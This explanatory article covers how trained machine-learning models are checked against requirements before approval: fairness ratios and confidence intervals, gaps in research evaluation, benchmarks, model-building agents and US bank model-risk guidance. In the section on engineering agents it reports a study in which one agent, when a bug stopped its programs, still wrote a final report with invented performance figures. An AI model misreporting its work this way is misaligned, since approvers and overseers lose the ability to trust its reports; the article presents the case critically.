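# How a finished machine-learning model is checked against its requirements before approval

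## What has to be decided before a trained model is put to use

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph of a mole, into an output, such as a score or a category. Developers choose a general form for the program, collect past examples with known answers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. It becomes a *finished model* when the developers submit it for approval and no longer intend to change it. *Approval* is a decision by a named person or body that an organization may put the model to use, with or without conditions.

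The evidence for deciding whether to put a model to use usually begins with *offline evaluation*, which means testing the model on stored data before it affects anyone. The developers keep some examples, called the test set, out of training and run the finished model on them. The model's accuracy is the share of these examples for which its output matches the known answer. The test set is kept separate because a model can do very well on its own training examples and badly on everything else. Even a separate test set can give too high a score. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin photographs. A hospital often has several of the same patient, and if developers split the collection by photograph instead of by patient, the score is a poorer guide to how the model will do on new patients.

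### Why accuracy does not settle it

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a skin-cancer app that has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is rare. If 2 people in 1,000 have it, a program that always outputs "no melanoma" is right about the other 998, so it is 99.8% accurate but never finds a cancer. Accuracy counts a missed cancer (a false negative) and a false alarm (a false positive) as one error each, even though they are very different for the patient.

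Training time is another figure developers have readily available, but it matters even less to users. Developers train each version once, while users wait for every answer. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes a fictional founder whose speech-recognition models beat the best published accuracy by a wide margin. The customers' recordings turn out to be noisier than the research data, the customers lose patience after 15 minutes, and cloud costs use up the profit. One customer complains publicly that transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular are barely intelligible. The accuracy figure was correct, but it measured only part of what mattered to the customers.

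In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 practitioners which model properties they test or should test. Accuracy and closely related measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, while response delay and bias made up about 6% each. Fairness was named explicitly twice and privacy once. The researchers describe accuracy as overwhelmingly dominant, which seems a bit strong, since about four in five answers named something else and the question mixed what people test with what they think they should test. Their explanation for the focus on accuracy is more useful than the percentages. They say that many of a model's requirements come from the system around it, and that in many organizations nobody passes these on to the people who build the model.

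A *requirement* is a condition the model must satisfy before anyone accepts, integrates or uses it, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For example, answers may have to come back quickly. To check a requirement, somebody needs a *metric* and a *threshold*. The metric is a quantity measured on the model, such as the seconds between request and answer. The threshold is the value of the metric that separates acceptable from unacceptable, such as two seconds.

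*The Checking Problem* (2026) gives a worked set of requirements for document-reading tools in regulated firms. Accuracy must reach 0.99 across every case and every repeated run, and identical input must return identical output. Any passage the tool cites must occur in the source document, with a threshold of 0.95. The tool's stated confidence must also separate its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring at least 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 means it does not distinguish them. A successful demonstration to a steering committee tests only the accuracy requirement, once, on an easy document. Some projects set no such figures, and the participants in the public-sector project behind *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) had no shared numerical threshold.

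### Requirements beyond accuracy

*Fairness* has many meanings. The one that an approver can test is a stated limit on how far a model's decisions or errors may differ between groups of people. For decisions, a common metric is the *selection ratio*: the share of one group that the model selects, divided by the share of another group that it selects. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in the two groups and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the numbers selected, then

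$$\text{selection ratio} = \frac{s_2/n_2}{s_1/n_1}.$$

If a model picks 20 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men for interview, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) expresses the same ratio in counts.

For errors, one metric is the *false-positive rate by group*. Take only the people in group $g$ for whom the right answer is "no", and find the share of them for whom the model's output was "yes":

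$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{FP}_g}{\text{FP}_g + \text{TN}_g},$$

where FP counts the false positives and TN the true negatives, the people with a correct "no". Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks 60 of 2,000 honest payments by customers under 25, and 80 of 8,000 honest payments by everyone else. The rates are 3% and 1%, so an honest young customer is three times as likely to end up with a useless card at the checkout. (Who suffers from a false positive depends on what "yes" stands for. In lending, where "yes" is a loan, a false positive is a borrower who does not repay, and the lender takes at least the first loss.)

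*Explainability* is the degree to which a stated audience can learn why a model produced an output. The requirement has to name the audience because different people need different explanations. Someone refused a phone contract wants to know which fact counted against them, such as an unpaid bill, while an engineer looking for a fault in the same model needs a different and much longer explanation.

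*Robustness* is the degree to which a model keeps working when inputs are noisy, rare or unlike its training data. A dictation app that works well in a quiet office should still produce readable text in a car with the window open.

A *business constraint* is a limit that the organization sets, such as cost, response time, staff capacity or a required gain in revenue. For example, a card-fraud check has to finish while the customer is standing at the till, so a slow model is useless there even if it is the most accurate one available. Course slides from Carnegie Mellon University use card fraud as an exercise in such constraints, describing a service with a very high volume of transactions, little money to spend on each, and frequent updates.

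### Two models and one threshold

Requirements like these can rule out the most accurate model. Suppose a lender tests two finished models on the same 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group 1 and 200 from group 2. The lender requires a selection ratio of at least 0.80.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 89% |
| Selected from group 1 | 240 of 800 (30%) | 224 of 800 (28%) |
| Selected from group 2 | 42 of 200 (21%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |
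| Selection ratio | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Ratio of at least 0.80? | No | Yes |

Model B meets the lender's required ratio and Model A does not, but Model B makes 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The table doesn't show whether meeting the ratio justifies those extra mistakes. The lender made that judgment, knowingly or not, when it turned the ratio into a requirement.

Choosing a metric also requires judgment. Suppose 30% of group 1 and 21% of group 2 would repay a loan. A model that never made a mistake would select exactly those people. Its false-positive rate would be zero in both groups, but its selection ratio would be 0.70, so it would fail on that metric. One might respond by dropping the selection ratio, or by asking why the groups' finances differ and whether a lender's decisions should reflect that difference. Testing can't settle which response is right. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision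 Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists several more fairness metrics and cites research on how they conflict, so an approver who asks for "fairness" needs to name a metric before the model can be tested for it.

The 0.80 is assumed for the example. It resembles the "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 US hiring guidelines. Under the rule as published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the guidelines, the number is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) distinguishes the ratio from the legal finding of discrimination by effect.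 The rule's place in hiring is also now in doubt, since Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines, apparently these ones, has gone to the White House for review.

### What 200 applicants can show

Model B's ratio of 0.86 is above the required 0.80, but it is based on only 48 selected members of group 2. If the model had selected 44, the ratio would have been 0.79 and B would have failed. A different batch of 200 applicants could easily produce a change of that size by chance.

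A *confidence interval* puts a number on the luck. The lender cares about B's true ratio, the one it would show over an endless supply of applicants like these. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value about 95 times in 100. For a ratio $R$ of two shares, a standard method works on the logarithm:

$$\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{s_2}-\frac{1}{n_2}\right)+\left(\frac{1}{s_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}.$$

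For B, the bracket for group 2 is $1/48 - 1/200 = 0.0158$ and the bracket for group 1 is $1/224 - 1/800 = 0.0032$. The square root of their sum is 0.138, and 1.96 times that is 0.27. Converting back from logarithms means dividing and multiplying 0.857 by $e^{0.27}$, about 1.31, and the interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.12. (The method in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) puts equal distances on either side of the estimate and gives about 0.63 to 1.09. The difference is immaterial here.)

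So the test results are compatible with a true ratio of 0.65, worse than the 0.70 that model A failed with, and also with a model that slightly favors group 2. Model B's measured ratio passed, but this does not establish that the model meets the requirement.

"At least 0.80" is therefore an incomplete requirement, because it doesn't specify how sure the approver has to be. If the approver takes measured ratios at face value, B passes and A fails. If the whole interval must lie above 0.80, both fail, and so would a model that selected exactly 28% of each group, since its interval would start at 0.78. If the approver rejects a model only when the whole interval lies below 0.80, both pass, because even A's interval, which runs from 0.52 to 0.93, extends above the threshold. These rules apply different burdens of proof to the same data and threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that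 setting a threshold includes choosing how much of the plausible range should fall on the right side of it.

More data narrows the interval, but slowly. If B kept selecting 28% and 24% of the two groups, the lower end of its interval would reach 0.80 only at about 15,400 applicants, some 3,100 of them from group 2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, whose bracket in the formula is about five times the other. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) proves a similar result for a broader class of group differences, with an interval that widens as the sample shrinks and as the smaller group's share of it shrinks. More sophisticated statistics can't always make up for a tiny group. The bootstrap, a popular method, redraws the test set at random many times and measures how much the metric varies, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes its intervals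 as unreliable when samples are extremely small. When numbers are too small, the EEOC guidelines suggest looking at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

This arithmetic assumes that future applicants resemble the 1,000 in the test. If the lender moves into a new region, the interval does not apply to applicants there, however many old records were used to calculate it.

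### Better, good enough, and who may say so

A is probably more accurate than B, but whether luck could explain its lead of 20 correct answers depends on how many applicants only one of the models got right. If A alone was right about 35 applicants and B alone about 15, luck is an unlikely explanation, but it could easily explain counts of 110 and 90. Much of machine-learning research involves comparisons of this kind.

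The best model in a comparison may still not be good enough to use, so that has to be decided separately. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) scored five models that predict kidney disease against a checklist of eight criteria. Four of the models tied for first place with 4 points out of 16, and none of the five passed. One criterion set a limit of 0.05 on how much the error in a model's predicted probabilities could differ between age groups, but the measured differences ranged from 0.148 to 0.209.

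How well a model must perform also depends on its intended use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a melanoma detector that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, and argue that it would have to outperform dermatologists. The same detector might be acceptable with a lower score if it were an extra aid alongside visits to a general practitioner. Setting a threshold by comparison with people still requires someone to choose between, for example, the average dermatologist and the best one. A rubric for outside assessors in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes the question "Does the chosen model meet the goals set in previous stages?", which assessors can answer only if the team set goals earlier.

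The organization must also decide who can approve the model. Developers know the model best, but they also have the most to gain from its approval. *Independent validation* is critical testing of a model by people who did not build it and have the standing to stop it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, uses the term "effective challenge" and calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Without that standing and influence, even an excellent validation report can be ignored. The guidance also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misuse it, so a validator has to examine the intended use as well as the test scores.

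Some rules do not require an outside validator. The European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems without setting a number, and in most cases it lets the provider assess its own compliance. Who does the assessment could determine whether model B is approved. A developer could report 0.86 against a requirement of 0.80 and pass the model, but a validator with the power to refuse could send it back, or let the lender start using it on condition that someone recomputes the ratio once a few thousand members of group 2 have applied.

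## What research papers report when they evaluate a model

Research papers contain many of the public examples of how to evaluate a model, so developers who need evidence for an approver may well copy them. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and three other Google researchers examined how 200 papers evaluated models. The papers came from three leading conferences: ACL (language processing), CVPR (computer vision) and MICCAI (medical images).

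### What the 200 papers contain

The researchers took 20 papers from each ACL meeting from 2017 to 2021. They drew 25 at random from each CVPR meeting from 2019 to 2021 and from MICCAI 2021, which made 100 papers on language and 100 on images. They divided the papers among themselves by field and revised their categories as they went. For each paper, they recorded the metrics, the origin of the test data, and any analysis reported with the scores. Five papers evaluated no model, so the counts cover the other 195.

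| | ACL | CVPR | MICCAI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that evaluate a model | 97 | 73 | 25 | 195 |
| Test data from the training distribution | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Test data from elsewhere | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Test data come "from the training distribution" when, for example, researchers shuffle one collection and set part of it aside. Of the 195 papers, 142 tested on no other kind of data. One exception was a language paper whose model was trained on texts about earthquakes and tested on texts about floods.

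Error bars, which show a range around a score, such as a confidence interval, appeared in 13% of the papers, and significance tests in 16%. Many papers called a result "significantly better" in the everyday sense, but the researchers counted only actual calculations. They also looked for error analysis, the study of which cases a model gets wrong and why. They give no count for it, but their impression is that papers typically include neither error analysis nor concrete examples of a model's behavior.

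Accuracy and its close relatives were the most common metrics, in 76 papers. F-scores and the equivalent measures of overlap between image regions appeared in 74, precision (the share of a model's "yes" outputs that are right) in 48, and measures of the area under a curve in 44. Most of these metrics blur the difference between kinds of error. The usual F-score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}},$$

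where TP counts the true positives, FP the false positives and FN the false negatives. Suppose two models examine the same 2,000 skin photographs, 200 of which show melanoma. One misses 20 melanomas and raises 70 false alarms, while the other misses 50 and raises 25. Both have an $F_1$ of 0.80, and the model that misses 30 more cancers has the higher accuracy, 96.25% against 95.5%. Area-under-the-curve measures have a different drawback. They average over many possible cut-offs between "yes" and "no", but a clinic has to choose one.

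Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses in their sample of papers, although fairness in machine learning was already a mainstream concern in 2017, when the sample begins. The papers rarely broke down their scores by subgroup, and few discussed trade-offs such as the one between accuracy and the amount of computation needed.

### Judging a method and judging an application

These omissions would be alarming in a file that recommended a model for use, but most of the papers had another purpose. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations of the *learner*, the procedure that turns data into a model, from evaluations of an *application*, in which a particular model will work among particular people and machines. A researcher who invents a training procedure builds a model mostly to find out whether the procedure works, and the model itself may never go into use, so it makes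 sense to measure accuracy on fresh examples of the same kind. An approver, however, must judge one model for one intended use. Hutchinson and colleagues compare this to judging whether a glass is good, which depends on whether it is for a toddler or for serving wine to the boss.

The trouble starts when someone takes a score from the first kind of evaluation as an answer to the approver's question. Hutchinson and colleagues break that step into six assumptions, which they write roughly like this:

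$$\text{Understand}(M+E)\approx U(M+E)\approx U(\hat Y,X,Y)\approx U(\hat Y,Y)\approx \mathbb{E}[U(\hat y,y)]\approx P(\hat y=y)\approx P(\hat y'=y')$$

Here $M$ is the model, $E$ its surroundings, $U$ its usefulness, $X$ the inputs, $Y$ the right answers and $\hat Y$ the model's outputs. Small letters stand for single cases, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over them and $P$ for a probability, and the primes mark test data. On the left is what an approver wants to know, and on the right is accuracy on a test set. Each "≈" is one assumption. The researchers illustrate them with an imaginary app that identifies the groceries in a blind person's pantry from photographs:

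1. *Only consequences matter.* An approver who sees only results doesn't find out whether the developers obtained the photographs ethically, or whether any blind people helped to design the app.
2. *The surroundings can be left out.* The app might pass a photograph to a human helper when the model is unsure. A slightly less accurate model with a good sense of when to do that could serve people better, but its accuracy score would not reflect this.
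3. *The inputs stop mattering once the model has produced its outputs.* An accuracy of 95% could mean 97% on 9,000 photographs of common products and 77% on 1,000 photographs of uncommon ones. People who cook less common cuisines, or who need special food for medical reasons, would get most of the bad answers. This assumption also rules out any comparison between groups of people.
4. *Benefits and harms fit on one scale and can be averaged.* If the average is over photographs, someone who takes 500 counts 500 times as much as someone who takes one. What the app does for a person's independence probably isn't in the average at all.
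5. *All mistakes are equally bad.* Mixing up two shapes of pasta costs the user very little, whereas mixing up two foods, one of which contains an allergen, could put the user in hospital.
6. *The test data resemble the real inputs.* Blind photographers may produce pictures with different lighting, focus and framing from those in the test set.

Few researchers would agree with all six assumptions if asked, and a paper that only compares learning methods doesn't need them. But a reader has to accept all six to treat test accuracy as fitness for use. More careful evaluations usually drop one or two. A typical robustness test, for example, drops the sixth by using harder test data, but still reports plain accuracy. Some of the gaps are easy to close. A developer who has the test results can list false positives and false negatives separately in a few minutes, but finding out how people will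 use the app takes much more work.

### The case for a narrow test

A *benchmark* is a shared dataset and metric that researchers use to compare models, and a *leaderboard* is the resulting ranking. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems defends benchmarks while accepting the usual criticisms that they narrow research, encourage gaming, reinforce biases and give a skewed picture of what models can do.

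The first argument for shared benchmarks is that they make results comparable. Researchers who use the same inputs and predict the same thing remove a large source of variation between their results. Without benchmarks, according to *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018), the field would be left with rhetoric and "incomparable anecdotes". If every paper instead reported accuracy, speed, fairness and energy use on different data, readers would know more about each model, but they could not rank two methods without deciding how much accuracy to give up for speed. Hardt describes a related problem in benchmarks that combine many language tasks into one ranking. More varied tasks make the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and adding weak models can reorder the strongest ones.

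Hardt also presents evidence that narrow tests have worked. Rankings of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agree with their rankings on the much bigger ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings carry over well to many other datasets. Researchers built "ImageNot" from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

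This seems to show that narrow tests are useful for research, but it helps an approver much less. An approver usually has to compare a model's score with a threshold, and scores change from one dataset to the next even when the order of the models doesn't. The order is also based only on accuracy. In the lending example, models A and B changed places when they were ranked by selection ratio, and a model that ranks higher offline may still bring the business no benefit. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, cites research showing that rankings are stable only when all the models were trained on the same data. A hospital choosing between two vendors' products can't normally assume that. Hardt makes a similar point about language models, whose training data are so vast that nobody can tell how well they prepared each model for the test.

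A shared, narrow test also has to be able to distinguish between the methods, and many tests can't. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) studied 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, 126 on image classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining something such as a tumor). More than 80% claimed their new method beat the existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

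In the classification papers, the winning method's median lead over the runner-up was 0.01 in accuracy, which amounts to five images on the median test set of 500. Christodoulou and colleagues used each paper's reported results to estimate the probability that the winning method was not really better than the runner-up. That probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% for 58% and 25% of them, respectively. A test set would need to be at least eight times the median size to support a claim of a 0.01 lead in accuracy.

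These are estimates, because the researchers didn't have the raw results and had to use other datasets to judge how often two models get the same images right. They repeated the calculation with higher and lower values and reached the same conclusion. A paper that compares learning methods can reasonably leave out fairness or response time, but it still needs error bars to support that comparison.

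### What has changed since 2022

Conferences have tried to change what authors report. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist, which *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reproduces. Authors state whether they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. Under the guidelines, they should also explain how they calculated them. In language processing, EMNLP made a section on limitations mandatory in 2022. *What Limits Us?* (2026) finds that the share of papers admitting to a limited scope rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. The typical limitations section is only about 140 to 150 words. An approver who reads that a model has been used only with English news can ask for other tests, but the admission doesn't replace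 those tests.

Checklists don't seem to have greatly changed reporting. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) tracked how fully papers describe the people who label their data. Reporting at ACL and two related conferences had been improving before 2022 and then leveled off, with no strong immediate rise after ACL introduced its checklist. The study suggests that the checklist may have made reporting more uniform.

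*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger review than the 2022 one and covers language models. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is close to the 2022 figure for significance tests, but the samples are too different to establish a trend. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain language. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of *construct validity*, meaning that the test measures the ability it is named for. A "reasoning" benchmark lacks construct validity if models can pass it by recalling answers.

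*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. This is a stronger claim than the review makes. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still rank models sensibly, as ImageNet did for years before anyone checked. But an approver has no grounds for relying on its scores until someone provides that evidence.

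*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reports that recent commercial model releases often include only one bias benchmark, the accuracy score on a test called BBQ, and describes this as a significant gap. That score also has little to do with a requirement such as a limit on how many honest customers a bank may block in each age group.

### When software agents build the models

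Leaderboards now also guide software that builds models by itself. An *agent* here is a language model with tools that let it write code, run it, look at the results and try again. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from OpenAI, collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. Each competition has one metric, and the benchmark's headline score is the percentage of attempts that would have won a medal against the original human entrants. The best agent at launch scored 16.9%. By November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues) had reached 70.7% within the standard 24 hours and 76.0% within 48.

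These agents are now very good at raising a given metric. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their competitions have clear problem statements, clean data and clear metrics, whereas in real research finding the data and the metric is often part of the problem. Approvers often face the same problem. A medal is also a rank, so it has the same limits as other ranks. Where fewer than 250 teams took part, a place in the top 40% earns bronze. Which agent wins can also depend on how the results are summarized. In *MLE-World* (2026), which used 17 of the tasks, one strategy beat another by 9.8 percentage points in gold medals but was 4.4 points behind in its average position on the leaderboards. More than half of all the golds came from a single task with few human entrants.

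In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build a model that detects skin cancer and does so about equally well on light and dark skin. The agents had a training set of over 17,000 photographs with skin-tone labels. The researchers tested the resulting models on 656 photographs from a different collection, balanced between light and dark skin. A panel of three dermatologists had also classified these 656 photographs.

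The instructions came in four versions. The plainest was a dermatologist's request for a model, with no mention of fairness. The next added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third named a metric, the gap in AUC between light and dark skin, and the most detailed also suggested methods for reducing that gap. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless spot, so random guessing gives 0.5. Each agent worked through each version seven times, for 28 runs per agent.

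Every model the agents built scored at least 10 points below the dermatologists in AUC. Models programmed by human experts beat the agents' models on both AUC and fairness, and their results varied much less. Asking the agents for a fair model did not reliably produce one. When AIDE was given the plain request or the one-sentence hint, none of its programs read the skin-tone column. When the instructions named the metric, three of seven programs correctly monitored the gap and tried to reduce it, and with the most detailed instructions all seven did. The gap still didn't shrink, because the models were often close to chance on the darkest skin, and giving those photographs more weight in training didn't help. In some runs a bug stopped all of AIDE's programs from running, but the agent still wrote a final report with invented performance figures, and an approver who read only that report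 could not have known they were invented.

This was one task, and the agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1. AIDE was the agent that scored 16.9% on MLE-bench, so its results are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 would do. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with somewhat newer models, including GPT-5. On medical-imaging challenges, most of the agents' entries ranked at the very bottom against human experts.

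Richter and colleagues point out another problem, which better agents won't solve. Fourteen of MLE-bench's 75 competitions are medical, including one on melanoma whose photographs have no skin-tone labels. An agent could win a gold medal in that competition with a model that fails on dark skin, and nobody could detect the failure from the benchmark's data, because scoring each group separately requires knowing who belongs to it.

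Missing demographic labels are common in medical imaging. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 competition tasks from 2018 to 2023. The organizers reported the patients' sex distribution for 30% of the tasks and a sufficiently detailed age distribution for 5%. Data from the United States appeared in 70% of the tasks and data from Africa in 1%, and the median task drew on a single medical center. If a hospital requires similar error rates for men and women, a winning score on most of these tasks can't show that a model meets the requirement. The hospital would have to obtain the missing labels or assemble its own test set, with enough patients in each group for usefully narrow confidence intervals.

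## A credit model: independent validation, fair lending and reasons for refusal

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued joint guidance (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering) on how banks should manage the risks of their models. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). It covers much of what research papers leave out, such as tests on data from a later period and a clear statement of the model's purpose, but it doesn't cover fairness.

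Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets has trained a model to decide who gets a personal loan. The model uses about 200 facts about an applicant to estimate the probability that they will default, meaning stop repaying. The bank plans to refuse anyone whose probability is above 10%.

### From submission to approval

The bank must first decide how closely to examine the model. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, this depends on the model's *materiality*, which combines its purpose with the bank's exposure to it. Exposure means how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output, and one measure of it is the size of the loan portfolio. A model that decides on $5 billion of loans needs rigorous checks. If a model only forecasts calls to the help desk, the bank may only need to keep it on a list and notice if someone starts using it for something more important.

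The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are problems for the bank, such as losses and errors in financial statements. A small loan program could therefore be immaterial to the bank even if it matters a great deal to rejected applicants.

*Effective challenge*, the critical analysis by independent experts with the standing to get things changed, should continue from development through monitoring after approval. A validator might ask why the developers left out loans made in 2020, and whether including them changes the results. The guidance treats the rigor of the review as more important than organizational structure and doesn't require a separate validation department, although it does recommend clear responsibilities where developers and validators have conflicting incentives.

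Validation has three components. The first is *conceptual soundness*, or whether the model's design makes sense. The validator examines the developers' assumptions, their choice of data and the tests they ran. A machine-learning model may have no underlying theory to examine, so the guidance suggests comparing it with other models or using measures of interpretability, which show how the inputs affect the output. For example, the validator might find that the predicted risk falls when an applicant's missed payments go from three to four, perhaps because the few people in the training data with four missed payments happened to repay. The model could need correcting even if its overall accuracy were excellent.

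*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Before approval, this means using old loans. For example, the developers could train the model on loans from 2020 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023, which is an *out-of-time* test. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers from 2023 a default probability of 4%. About 40 should have defaulted, and if borrowers default independently of each other, the number would usually fall between 28 and 52. If 62 defaulted, the model probably underestimates the risk. A recession could have the same effect, because it hits many borrowers at once, so the validator has to look for the cause. The guidance refers to a bank's "established performance thresholds" but doesn't suggest any, so the bank has to decide whether 62 is acceptable.

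*Ongoing monitoring* repeats such comparisons after approval, as the bank's products, customers and markets change. If the model gets worse, the bank can retrain it, rebuild it or add an overlay, which adjusts the model's output. For example, an overlay might multiply every predicted risk by 1.3 during a recession.

Validation generally comes before first use, but the guidance allows exceptions, for example when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people who rely on the model, and add controls. For example, the bank might cap loans at $3,000 and have staff review every refusal until the validators finish. The guidance sets no deadline for completing the validation, so a bank that wants one has to set it at the start.

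The same principles apply if the bank buys the model. The seller may keep the code and training data secret, but the bank still has to understand the design and compare the outputs with real outcomes.

### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance doesn't specify a fairness test or a numerical threshold for any metric. A bank could follow all of it and still use a model that approves 30% of applicants from one group and 15% from another, as long as the predicted defaults matched the actual ones.

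Following the guidance is also optional. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 version as binding. The agencies can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. But in August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a definition of that phrase, and the OCC (2026) wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. A bank with a missing validation report is therefore unlikely to face serious supervisory action unless the model could also cause it a large financial loss.

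The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The personal-loan model is neither, so the guidance covers it, but not a chatbot that interviews applicants and recommends a decision. A commentary in American Banker supports removing language models from a framework designed for older statistical models, but criticizes the agencies for not providing another framework for them.

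The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order.) The OCC lists credit decisions among the uses covered, but says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, while the principles of the April guidance apply to other models. The framework's sixteen components come under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

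For an agent that collects an applicant's documents and decides on the loan, an examiner might ask:

- what the agent may do, and which systems it may open (purpose);
- how much harm a wrong refusal would do, and whether the bank could reverse it (risk);
- whether a person approves each decision or only watches and can step in (control);
- who is accountable for the agent (oversight);
- how the bank would keep lending if it had to switch the agent off (resilience);
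- what evidence shows that all these arrangements work (assurance).

How strict the controls should be depends more on the possible consequences than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's AI framework for banks creates no enforceable requirements. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework doesn't address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group also finds the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*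 (2026).

Both criticisms have some basis. Morrison Foerster's summary lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI, and acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain. But allowing a bank to consider explainability falls well short of requiring an explanation. On the second point, the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, while the governance component suggests that a board may set a separate appetite for AI risk. The two statements are compatible, but they give a board little guidance on what the OCC expects.

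### Giving an applicant the reasons

The requirements for fairness and explanation come from a different law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires lenders to notify applicants they refuse, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for those reasons.

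A letter doesn't meet this requirement if it says only that the applicant's score was too low or refers only to the bank's internal standards. The reasons must be factors that the model actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. According to the official commentary on the regulation, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor predicts default. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

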